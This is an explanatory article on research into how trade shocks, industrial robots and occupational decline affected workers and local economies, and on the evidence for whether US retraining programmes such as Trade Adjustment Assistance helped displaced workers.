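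The evidence for a lower employment rate is good for 2010 but weaker for 2019, when the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Judging by population counts, one standard deviation of exposure seems to have added 5 percent to the working-age population, or only 3 percent after an adjustment for earlier population patterns. But with 3 percent growth, the employment rate in the example would hardly have fallen. The job gain could be anywhere from 7 to 415 jobs.

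All of the gain in total jobs came after 2010, and most of it after 2014. A machinist who was 50 when the plant closed in 2003 would have been over 60 by 2014.

### Who got the new jobs

The payroll records follow individuals, so Autor and colleagues could work out where the additional workers came from. The next table shows this for the 211 extra jobs in the example.

| Source of the change by 2019 | Jobs |
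|---|---|
| More workers who were under 18 in 2000 | +168 |
| More adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +104 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other areas | +29 |
| Fewer workers reaching 65 | +10 |
| More people who had a job in 2000 but not in 2019 | −42 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other areas | −58 |
| Total | +211 |

Former factory workers took very few of the new jobs. On net, only 20 workers moved from local factories to other local employers, equal to 6 percent of the 349 jobs the area gained outside manufacturing. In their 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues call the adjustment "generational".

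Exposed areas did not have unusually many children in 2000, so the new young workers were not simply the result of an earlier baby boom. The records don't show whether these workers grew up locally or moved there before taking their first job. The adults with no recorded job in 2000 include immigrants who arrived later and Americans who were studying, raising children or serving in the military at the time.

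Women held 154 of the 211 extra jobs, college graduates 192 and US-born Hispanics 135. Immigrant graduates who were neither white, Black nor Hispanic, most of them Asian, held 82. These groups overlap. US-born white and Black workers had held about three-quarters of factory jobs in 2000, but together they gained no jobs overall.

Autor and colleagues found that immigrants accounted for the entire increase in women who were already adults in 2000 and started work later. This suggests that the increase did not come from the wives of laid-off men taking jobs to replace the lost wages.

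Health care and education provided 159 of the 349 new jobs outside manufacturing, many of them in doctors' offices, pharmacies and schools. Grocery stores and supercentres added 60, and restaurants 40. These industries mostly pay less than factories. Employment in the bottom third of earnings rose by 1.31 percent of the initial population, compared with 0.80 percent in the upper two-thirds. All of the net growth was in industries with below-average wage premiums.

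The number of graduates in the highest third of earnings rose by 92. The number of people without a degree fell by 79 in that third and rose by 77 in the lowest. A town can therefore have more well-paid residents than before and still have few good jobs for a former assembler.

Autor and colleagues suggest that retirement benefits partly explain how an area that sells fewer goods to the rest of the country can support more shops and clinics. When a former factory worker retires, Social Security and Medicare bring in money from outside the area, and much of it pays for local health care. Services also tend to employ more workers per dollar of output than factories do. The population over 65 grew faster in exposed areas, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

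### Why fewer people left

Out-migration from the hardest-hit places fell, although economists had expected many workers to leave, which would have spread the losses across the country. By 2019, for every 10,000 adults in 2000, 29 fewer workers had left for a job in another area, and 58 fewer had arrived from one. Migration shrank the local workforce only because fewer workers moved in. That may reduce competition for local jobs, but it doesn't move laid-off workers to places with better ones.

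The figure of 29 is imprecise, and the true overall effect could be zero. The pattern is clearer by education. Among people without a degree, 76 fewer left and 108 fewer arrived, while 46 more graduates left and 51 more arrived. Workers in the lowest third of earnings became less likely to leave, and those in the highest third became more likely to.

Autor and colleagues list several possible reasons why out-migration fell, but their data can't settle which is right.

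**House prices and benefits.** Rents and house prices tend to fall when a local industry collapses. If a worker could earn $300 a month more in another city but would pay $400 more in rent, moving would leave them $100 a month worse off. Benefits also encourage people to stay, because a fixed payment buys more where housing is cheap. This would explain why low-paid workers in particular stayed, since they depend most on benefits and usually spend a larger share of their income on rent. But out-migration dropped within two years of the start of the import surge, which was probably too soon for house prices to be the main cause.

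**Family ties and a lack of savings** help explain why few people leave a struggling town. A parent who relies on grandparents for childcare may turn down a better job 500 miles away, and someone without savings may be unable to pay a deposit on a flat. But workers in other towns also have relatives and bills, so these reasons don't explain as well why fewer people leave struggling towns than other towns. Losing a job could make both problems worse, though. Immigrants, who often have fewer local ties, did become more likely to leave exposed areas.

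Few workers may have moved because demand for their skills was weak elsewhere too. A laid-off furniture worker might normally look for work in another furniture town, but Chinese imports were hurting those towns at the same time. This would explain why both departures and arrivals fell, and why graduates, whose skills were still in demand in other cities, left in greater numbers.

Weak demand elsewhere seems the most convincing of these explanations. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that less-educated Americans did move in response to mass layoffs and to the rise and fall of coal mining, so they are not generally unwilling or unable to move. But the study can't show where the missing newcomers would have come from, which would be an important test. Which explanation is right matters for policy because a moving grant would help workers who can't afford a deposit, but not those whose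 skills no other town needs.

A model in which people move easily, such as the one by Caliendo and colleagues, might predict the number of factory jobs in a town quite well but be wrong about who bears the loss. The factory workforce shrinks by the same amount whether 100 young people stay out of the factories or 100 machinists move away. Autor and colleagues point out that trade models do not yet include the choices of young people and immigrants looking for their first American job, even though local economies adjusted mainly through those choices.

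### Areas with more graduates recovered better

Recovery also varied widely between regions. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used confidential records of nearly all private workplaces to study commuting zones from 1997 to 2007. It found that new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs on average, but that the gains were much larger in places with many graduates.

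The table shows how much each group's average exposure changed yearly job growth, as a percentage of all jobs in the area. The first group has an above-median share of graduates and includes much of the West Coast and many large cities. The second has fewer graduates and an above-median share of factory jobs, and includes much of the Midwest and South.

| | Areas with many graduates | Industrial areas with few graduates |
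|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.21% | −0.21% |
| Service jobs | +0.74% | +0.29% |
| All jobs | +0.53% | +0.08% |

The industrial areas lost no more factory jobs, as a share of all jobs, than other areas, even though their imports grew about 1.7 times as much. But they lacked growth in services.

Part of the reason is that many factories in the first group stayed open but stopped manufacturing. A plant that used to make electrical equipment might now design and market equipment made abroad. Such changes account for 40 percent of the factory jobs lost to Chinese competition in the study, and they happened almost exclusively in areas with many graduates.

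A plant that survives in this way may still have no work for its machinists. Bloom and colleagues could not follow individual workers, but Autor and colleagues could. They infer that few factory workers changed sectors along with their plant, because otherwise they would have found far more people moving from manufacturing to other sectors.

The two studies disagree about when the average area recovered. Bloom and colleagues find that services had made up for the losses by 2007, but Autor and colleagues find no full recovery until after 2010. Bloom and colleagues trace their disagreement with earlier work by Autor and co-authors to how each team classifies industries, scales imports and chooses its years. When they replaced three five-year periods starting in 1992 with the single period from 1997 to 2007, the estimated gain in service jobs more than tripled. An estimate that depends so much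 on the choice of years is weak evidence for an early recovery. The difference in service growth between the two groups of areas is more convincing, because it is statistically significant and fits what Autor and colleagues found about graduates.

The results also depend on whether researchers count jobs where people work or where they live. Bloom and colleagues found a small and uncertain increase in jobs in exposed areas, relative to population. But in figures based on where people live, unemployment rose and the employment rate fell. They think the most likely explanation is that more people commuted into these areas, especially to coastal cities. *Places versus people* also counts jobs by workplace, so the employment rate of local residents could have fallen by more than the one point in the example.

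### Brazilian regions where the losses grew

After Brazil cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, the regions that lost the most protection from imports fell further behind for two decades. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, found long declines in these regions' earnings and formal employment, which means jobs registered with the government. The effect on earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten.

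If workers moved freely, departures would gradually close the gap instead. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found support for an explanation in which few workers move and investment declines slowly. A factory owner who faces new competition won't usually scrap a working machine, but may not replace it when it wears out ten years later. Each machine that goes leaves less work for the people who stayed. Firms also benefit from having suppliers and customers nearby, so every closure makes the area a little less attractive to those that remain.

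*Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that regions' working-age populations did not change in response to the tariff cuts. At first, more people in the harder-hit regions were out of work. Later they found informal jobs, which employers don't register and which usually lack legal protections such as unemployment insurance. A count of everyone with a job, formal or informal, would therefore have shown a recovery. But Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that people who had worked in those regions before the tariff cuts were still falling further behind in formal employment and pay 20 years later.

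A similar decline in investment might explain why exposed American areas kept losing factory jobs after 2010, when China's market share had stopped growing. Autor and colleagues did not test this, and the American areas, unlike the Brazilian regions, had strong growth in registered service jobs.

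## When machines rather than imports remove the job

Imports can close a whole car-parts factory, but a welding robot takes over one task, and the bookkeeper and the canteen cook keep their jobs. If the robot also makes the parts cheaper, the factory may sell more of them and hire people for other work.

For the welders themselves, though, a robot can be worse than a factory closure. A welder whose factory loses its customers to Chinese competitors can look for welding work in an industry that imports don't threaten. But factories in every industry can buy the same robot, so welding jobs may become scarce everywhere.

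### Robots and local jobs

The International Federation of Robotics counts a machine as a robot only if it works without a human operator and its owner can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Its figures cover countries and industries but not towns, so researchers estimate a town's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, as they do for imports. They use robot purchases in other rich countries as the instrument.

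*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied this method to American commuting zones. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Nationally, that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*. An earlier version of the paper reports that the areas most exposed to robots had followed the same trends as others before 1990. It also reports that exposure to robots was only weakly related to exposure to Chinese imports, so those imports probably don't explain the losses.

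Germany uses many more robots per worker than the United States, but the areas exposed to them did not lose jobs overall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) covers 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot removed about 1.7 factory jobs and added about 2 jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security.

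Once Dauth and colleagues allow for the links between areas with similar industries, neither the loss of German factory jobs nor the gain in service jobs is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The gain in service jobs came from robots in the car industry. German carmakers export a lot, so cheaper production probably brought extra orders and more work for local suppliers. A country without such an industry could lose the factory jobs and gain little in return.

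German payroll records also show which groups had fewer people in factory jobs. The table gives the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers in an area that had 10,000 factory jobs in 1994.

| Factory workers in 2014 | Change |
|---|---|
| At the same plant as in 1994 | +17 |
| At a different plant from the one in 1994 | −25 |
| Started their working life after 1994 | −25 |
| Had a local job outside manufacturing in 1994 | −5 |
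| Worked in another area in 1994 | 0 |
| Had no job in 1994 | −9 |
| Total | −47 |

More than 80 percent of the shortfall consists of people who would otherwise have joined the factories later. Young people in these areas went into services instead. More of them got university degrees and fewer did apprenticeships, so Dauth and colleagues think they may even have come out ahead in the long run.

### Workers whose employers automated

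The most surprising result is in the first row of that table, which shows that robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their plant. To see how this affected earnings, Dauth and colleagues followed 720,562 people who were in manufacturing in 1994, when they were aged 22 to 44. As in the American study of Chinese imports, they compared workers at the 75th percentile of exposure, whose industries added 26 robots per 1,000 workers over the 20 years, with workers at the 25th percentile, whose industries added 5.5. The next table compares the two studies' results as percentages of one year's starting pay.

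| | First employer | Other manufacturers | Outside manufacturing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, United States, 16 years | −61% | +19% | −5% | −46% |
| Robots, Germany, 20 years | +43% | −37% | −15% | −9% |

Workers exposed to robots gained at their first employer and lost elsewhere, the reverse of the pattern for imports. Their total loss is too small to distinguish from zero.

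Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who had to leave their employer lost a lot. This is plausible, but the two negative figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The exposed workers spent 171 more days with their first employer than the others did, and 141 fewer days with other employers. At their starting pay, those 141 days would account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in their earnings from other employers.

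Workers spent more than half of the extra time at their first employer in a different occupation. In a separate analysis of local areas, workers who stayed at their plant tended to move into better-paid, less routine occupations. Employers may have wanted to keep people who knew the plant, but German unions and works councils also make layoffs expensive. Where union membership was above the median, robots raised the number of workers who stayed by twice as much as elsewhere and cut factory employment by only a third as much. These estimates are imprecise, and the areas may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that employers did not keep all of these workers by choice.

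Although the average loss was small, machine operators, whose work the robots did directly, lost 41 percent of a year's pay over the 20 years. That is nearly as much as the average American factory worker lost to Chinese imports. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much as the operators, while engineers and managers may have gained slightly.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) found that workers in the Netherlands lost 9 percent of one year's earnings over the five years after their employer automated. The study covers shops, warehouses and offices as well as factories. It uses data from 35,567 firms that reported how much they paid outside specialists for automation between 2000 and 2016, for instance to install self-service checkouts or automated customer service.

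Most firms usually spend little on automation but occasionally spend a great deal. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Bessen and colleagues therefore looked for years in which a firm's automation spending was at least three times its usual share of costs. About 29 percent of the firms had such a year. Because employment was already following different trends in firms that automated and firms that never did, the researchers relied on differences in when firms automated.

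The workers in the study, who had been with their firm for at least three years, became more likely to leave it. They lost earnings because they spent days without work, while daily pay hardly changed for those who had jobs. Benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings, and some older workers retired early. Losses were larger for older workers and in smaller firms. Spending on computers, by contrast, caused no such losses.

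Bessen, Goos and colleagues report in *Firm-Level Automation* (2020) that automating firms added jobs and revenue faster than other firms, though their job growth slowed sharply around the time they automated. A company can therefore expand its workforce and still push out some long-serving employees.

### When a whole occupation shrinks

A typist whose employer buys word processors can move to a firm that still needs typists, but that won't help for long if every firm is buying word processors. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) measures what this kind of decline costs workers over a career, using the occupations Swedish workers had in 1985 and each person's total earnings from 1986 to 2013.

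The researchers identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986 and 2018 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US government careers guide. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had fallen by at least 25 percent. They also used the guide to check whether technology was a likely cause and to see how much growth forecasters had expected in 1986. Swedish employment grew by 20 to 40 log points less in the declining occupations than in others, so the American classification works reasonably well for Sweden.

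Workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the 28 years than others of the same sex, age, education, income and location. Compared with similar people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2 percent less. Both figures probably overstate the harm, because new technology likely raised pay in other occupations. Edin and colleagues also found modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

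People in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent. The simplest theory of how people choose occupations predicts that better-paid workers would lose more. The best typists chose typing because they were unusually good at it, and few of them would be equally good cashiers, so they have more to lose by switching than poor typists do. Edin and colleagues suggest that the theory fails because switching is itself difficult, especially for people who would be less able in the new occupation. They may take longer to find a job there, for example. Some people also lose their job before they have decided to move.

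In their model, the expected loss is:

l = l_stay − p(l_stay − l_switch)

Here l_stay is the loss of a worker who stays in the occupation, l_switch is the loss of one who leaves, and p is the chance of leaving. If workers who stay lose 10 percent of their pay, those who leave lose 4 percent, and half leave, the average loss is 10 − 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7 percent. The average moves closer to 10 percent if leaving becomes harder or more expensive.

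In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2020), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that labour-saving technology lowers the earnings of American workers exposed to it, in white-collar as well as blue-collar jobs.

The Swedish averages include many people who never lost a job. Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels studied people who did, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes their results in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. The economists used two long-running US government surveys with more than 20,000 participants, one following people born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other following people born in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment and counted workers displaced from those occupations as displaced by technology.

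This definition depends on the worker's occupation, regardless of why the job ended. It would include a typist whose firm went bankrupt but exclude a worker replaced by a machine if the occupation was growing elsewhere. The study is therefore better evidence about losing a job in a shrinking occupation than about losing one to a machine.

Over the ten years after they lost their jobs, these workers' real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and their initial pay cut was more than 3 percent larger. Many moved down to more routine jobs because the technology that removed their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable elsewhere. Those who lost a job between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later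 and built up less wealth.

Cumulative losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupation more readily. Goldman's economists take this as a reason to worry less about new graduates. But their sample includes only people who had lost a job. In Germany, young people were affected mainly because factories stopped hiring them, and a study of displaced workers would miss that.

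### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The best comparison of existing workers with later entrants comes from telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. This was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network so that callers could dial for themselves.

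Smaller cities usually switched to dial telephone service all at once, and the timing was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. After a switch, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell 50 to 80 percent.

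Women who changed their names when they married are hard to trace from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website, which often link a woman's census records before and after marriage. They compared operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, in cities that switched and cities that did not.

Ten years later, operators from the cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 percent less on average than they would have without the switch. The pay comparisons use each occupation's typical pay in 1940 because earlier censuses did not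 ask about income. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer women had left paid work anyway when they married and had children.

A government survey from the time followed up 78 displaced operators a year later and found 18 working for the telephone company again and 33 working in other industries. Many of them had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, but they worked in different occupations. Among every 1,000 working women aged 16 to 25, there were 15 fewer operators, 8 more waitresses and 5 more typists and secretaries. Their occupations paid about 1 percent less on average. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found other work for women the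 telephone company no longer hired.

The evidence that overall employment held up is weaker than the evidence on existing operators. The lost jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of young women in these cities. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in their employment rate runs from about 0.8 percentage points lower to 0.9 higher, so it is possible that none of the lost jobs were replaced. New work also seems to have appeared more slowly in cities that relied on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

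### Gradual decline and sudden closure

Average losses from automation look much smaller than those from mass layoffs. The table converts the main results to a common scale, the percentage of earnings lost over the whole period. The percentages are calculated as if pay would otherwise have stayed level, and the layoff figures give less weight to later years, as Davis and von Wachter did.

| Cause | Whose losses | Years | Earnings lost |
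|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, Germany | Factory workers in more exposed industries | 20 | 0.4% |
| Robots, Germany | Machine operators in those industries | 20 | 2% |
| Automation, Netherlands | Workers with at least three years at the firm | 5 | 2% |
| Occupational decline, Sweden | Everyone who started in a declining occupation | 28 | 2–5% |
| Chinese imports, United States | Factory workers in more exposed industries | 16 | 3% |
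| Mass layoffs, United States | Only men who lost their jobs | 20 | 11–22% |

The last row is so much higher mainly because the other rows include people who kept their jobs. An average loss of 2 percent could mean that one worker in seven lost 15 percent and the other six lost nothing. The table therefore doesn't show that workers lose less when a machine takes their job than when their plant closes. Goldman's results suggest losing a job to a machine may hurt more, although the Dutch workers' daily pay held up.

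Slow decline harms the average worker less, mainly because fewer people lose their jobs. Take a company with 1,000 typists, of whom 50 retire or quit each year. If it needs 300 fewer typists in six years, it can stop replacing those who leave. If it has to cut 300 jobs within a year, it will have to lay off about 250 people, who will all be looking for work at the same time. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues compare their results with research on mass layoffs and conclude that automation is more gradual and displaces far fewer workers. Canadian factories adjusted to the tariff cuts of the 1990s in much the same way, by hiring fewer people.

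Time also helps the workers who do have to change jobs. An employer that stays in business can retrain a welder to maintain the robots. Workers who see their occupation shrinking can look for other work while they still have a wage, and avoid the long spells of unemployment that go with the largest pay losses. In Sweden, many people left declining occupations, which probably also protected those who stayed by reducing competition for the remaining jobs. And without a mass layoff, a town's shops and restaurants don't lose many customers at once.

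An occupation can decline slowly across a country while individual workers still lose their jobs suddenly. AT&T took nearly 60 years to replace its telephone operators. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that it took this long because the operators' work affected almost everything else the company did, and because mechanical switching paid off only in larger markets until the technology improved. But an operator in Lawrence lost her job when her own exchange switched. Lowell would need operators for another 14 years, but that was little help to her unless she could get there.

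Recessions can also speed up an occupation's slow decline. Edin and colleagues found that Swedish workers in declining occupations lost more during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008. Lichtenberg reports that American firms also cut routine jobs disproportionately in downturns. Displaced workers from shrinking occupations took longer to find work than other displaced workers, and the gap was about three weeks wider for those who lost their jobs in a recession. If an occupation shrinks by a third over 30 years, most of the decline could happen in a few bad years, when other employers are hiring least.

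## What public retraining did for displaced workers

Employers can often move workers into different jobs when the old ones disappear gradually, as German factories did when they installed robots, but when a whole plant closes, the government usually has to organise any retraining. In the United States, the main programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for courses and gave longer unemployment benefits to those who took them.

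### How a worker got help

Suppose a furniture plant closes in 2005 because its customers have switched to imports, and a 45-year-old machine operator loses her job. She can't apply for TAA by herself. A group of at least three workers, the employer, a union or a state career centre has to file a petition for the plant with the Department of Labor within a year. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman, 2018) reports that groups of workers filed 38 percent of petitions and employers filed 36 percent.

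An investigator in Washington then decides whether foreign competition caused the job losses, and can demand the firm's confidential records. In 2005 a plant could qualify if it had lost sales to imports, had moved production abroad, or was a supplier or customer of a firm that had. If the department certifies the petition, everyone who loses a job at the plant between about a year before the petition and two years after the decision is eligible.

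The state then gets a list of names from the employer and writes to the machine operator. She has to start training within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of losing her job, whichever is later, unless the state gives her a waiver. She chooses the course and TAA pays for it. After her 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefits, TAA pays the same weekly amount for up to 78 more weeks while she trains full-time. The median recipient's training cost $7,500 a year, and the extended benefits came to $15,000 a year.

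Most participants took short vocational courses. Eighteen percent attended a community college or another programme leading to a credential, and less than 1 percent trained on the job. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common occupations people trained for included computer operator, office clerk and medical assistant. Many people who had lost jobs making men's clothing trained as sewing-machine operators, which prepared them for work in the same industry.

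*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that among workers who had taken vocational training and had a job four years after their layoff, only 37 percent were in the occupation they had trained for.

### Why TAA reached so few people

President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to win support for lower tariffs, and Congress created it in 1962. But the rules were so strict that the government approved none of the first 26 applications, and nobody received help until 1969. Leibenluft (2026) tells this history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*.

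Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and applied the rules more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in each of the next two years. In 2009 Congress expanded TAA again and opened it to service workers. About 280,000 people qualified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980.

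Between 2004 and 2006, when Chinese imports were surging, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft compares these figures with the up to 2 million jobs that the United States lost to Chinese competition. The comparison is rough, because some of the 2 million were jobs that employers stopped filling, and TAA also covered workers who lost jobs to imports from other countries. But even if Chinese competition displaced only 1 million people from 2000 to 2007, or about 140,000 a year, at most about a third as many started TAA training each year.

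Workers could miss out on TAA at several stages. Someone had to know about the program and file a petition, and the Labor Department approved only about 63 percent of the workers covered by petitions between 1974 and 2016. In the mid-2000s, around half of eligible workers received no significant help. A cook whose restaurant closed after the factory layoffs couldn't qualify.

TAA lapsed on 1 July 2022 because Congress did not renew it. The U.S. Department of Labor says it can't accept new petitions or rule on old ones until further notice. The department's *Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) lists 1,147 petitions waiting as of March 2025, covering about 192,000 workers by the petitioners' estimates. Congress still funds help for people who were already receiving it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

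*H.R. 7805* (2026), introduced in the House in March, would bring TAA back. Members of Congress have also proposed help for workers displaced by AI, and many of their bills would create training programmes, according to *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026). So it matters whether TAA helped the people it did reach.

### Participants compared with other unemployed people

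The best-known evaluation concluded that TAA left its participants worse off. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates did the study for the Department of Labor, and D'Amico and Schochet summarise the results. The researchers matched participants, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with unemployed people who were not eligible for TAA but were similar in age, education, health, local area, previous pay and many other respects.

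Participants spent about eight times as many weeks in education and training as the comparison group. As expected, they earned much less for the first two years. In the fourth year they earned $3,300 less than the comparison group, or about the same if the comparison included only people who had used up their unemployment benefits.

Over the four years, the average participant lost $26,837, even after counting the extra benefits. The programme also cost everyone else $26,965 per participant, for a total loss to society of $53,802 per participant. These figures leave out any value TAA had in making trade deals easier to pass. D'Amico and Schochet calculate that even a modest contribution to freer trade would outweigh the costs, but that would not be evidence that the courses worked.

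About half of the participants covered by the $53,802 figure received extended benefits without any TAA-funded training, so the figure does not measure the cost of training alone. Those participants did worse than the trainees, but the programme's costs exceeded its benefits in every group the researchers examined, including the trainees.

A more serious problem is that workers who quickly find a good job have no reason to join a two-year programme, so participants may have had worse prospects than other unemployed people with the same work history. Comparing participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits reduces this bias but may overcorrect, because those people had already gone about six months without finding work. D'Amico and Schochet treat the estimates from the two comparisons as lower and upper limits on the true effect.

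### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman compared eligible and ineligible workers without relying on who chose to take part. Some investigators approve many more petitions than others, even in the same industry. If cases are assigned to investigators largely by chance, then whether a worker is eligible for help also depends partly on chance.

The method has five steps:

1. Calculate each investigator's leniency, which is the share of all their other cases that they approved. Leaving out the current case ensures that its own result can't affect the measure.
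2. Compare petitions from the same narrow industry, and adjust for how experienced and specialised the investigators are. The department assigns cases mainly by workload, but it also considers whether an investigator knows the industry.
3. Check that lenient investigators don't simply get workers with better prospects.
4. Measure how much leniency raises the chance of approval. In Hyman's data, an investigator who is 10 percentage points more lenient is about 6 points more likely to approve a given worker's petition.
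5. Divide the difference in workers' later earnings by the difference in their chance of approval.

Suppose two large groups of furniture workers lose their jobs. The first group's petitions go to investigators who approve 70 percent of their other cases, and the second group's go to investigators who approve 50 percent. The first group's approval rate will be about 12 points higher. If its members later earn $1,200 a year more on average, that entire gain must come from the extra 12 percent who were approved. Approval therefore raised their earnings by $1,200 / 0.12 = $10,000 a year each.

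Hyman applied this method to payroll records for about 300,000 workers from 24 states and Washington, D.C. Leniency was almost unrelated to the workers' characteristics and did not predict their earnings before the layoff. Both results suggest assignment was close to random.

Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years after the approval decision, they had still earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were not approved. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more of the time, and the rest from higher pay. But the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

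The benefit of retraining didn't shrink in states where TAA courses tended to be longer. Hyman suggests that short courses teach skills that employers want for only a few years. This is plausible, but course length wasn't randomly assigned, so states with longer courses may differ in other ways.

In areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. By contrast, workers without degrees in places hit by Chinese imports became less likely to leave. Some of them may have stayed partly because they lacked useful skills.

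### Which estimate to believe

| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar unemployed people who were not eligible | Workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Period | Job losses mostly in 2005 and 2006 | Petitions from 1990 to 2011 |
| Followed for | 4 years | 10 years |
| Results cover | People who received significant help | Everyone eligible, whether or not they took part |
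| Earnings after training | $3,300 lower in year 4, or no different | Higher at first, with no gain left by year 10 |
| Value to society | A loss of $53,802 per participant | A return of 0 to 9 percent a year |

The return in the last row depends on how much economic activity is lost when the government raises taxes to pay for TAA. The return is 9.1 percent if each extra dollar of tax costs the economy 25 cents in lost activity, and zero if it costs 75 cents.

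Bad timing explains part of the disagreement. About half of the trainees in the Mathematica study finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while many people in the comparison group had found work before it. Hyman's data also cover years when the economy was stronger.

D'Amico and Schochet also suggest that four years may be too short for the benefits of training to appear. But Hyman found that gains were largest soon after training and then faded, so the Mathematica study should have covered some of the best years.

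Hyman's comparison is the more convincing of the two because chance helped decide who was eligible. But the result applies mainly to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator mattered. Almost any investigator would have approved a plant that had obviously lost its customers to China.

I also find the size of Hyman's gain hard to believe.

 

Only about half of eligible workers in the Mathematica study received significant help, and those who didn't earned about the same as their comparison group. If the same was true in Hyman's sample, the $50,000 average gain means each worker who received significant help gained about $100,000 over ten years. These workers had earned $26,880 a year before the layoff, so the gain would be worth 3.7 years of pay. Davis and von Wachter put the cost of a layoff over 20 years at 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay. A short vocational course is unlikely to more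 than make up for that loss.

Hyman treats the low participation rate as a reason to think the benefits are understated. It is at least as good a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high, or that approval helped workers in some way other than training. Hyman acknowledges that it is puzzling for so few eligible workers to take part if the gains are that large.

Earlier studies fall between the two. Leibenluft describes a 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci that found no clear effect on employment for TAA recipients as a whole. But recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who didn't, and their earnings losses were 8 to 10 points smaller. Motivated people may be more likely to train, so these figures could also be too high. TAA training probably helped many of the people who took it, but by much less than $100,000 each.

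### Technical courses and a randomised experiment

How much a course raises a displaced worker's pay seems to depend heavily on its subject. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan reported in 2005 that a year of community college courses in Washington State raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. The gains were about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women in technical subjects, including health care, skilled trades, maths and science, while other courses raised earnings little or not at all.

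These students chose their own courses. Those who chose maths may have had better prospects than those who chose a general business course, even with the same work history, so part of the difference may come from the students rather than the courses.

The best test of public funding for training is the WIA Gold Standard evaluation. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 funded job-search help and training until a new law replaced it in 2014. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 36,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get individual help from staff, such as advice on choosing a career or help preparing applications. The third could get all of this plus money for training.

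In 2017, Kenneth Fortson and colleagues reported the 30-month results. People who could get help from staff earned more than those limited to basic services, but access to training money did not raise earnings further.

The experiment is good evidence that simply adding training money to an existing system may achieve little, and that help from a career adviser can be worth paying for. It doesn't show that training is useless. Many people without access to WIA money paid for courses in other ways, so the groups differed more in who paid than in how much they trained. Thirty months of follow-up is also short for someone who spends the first year or more in class. And the experiment included poor adults with little steady work as well as displaced workers.

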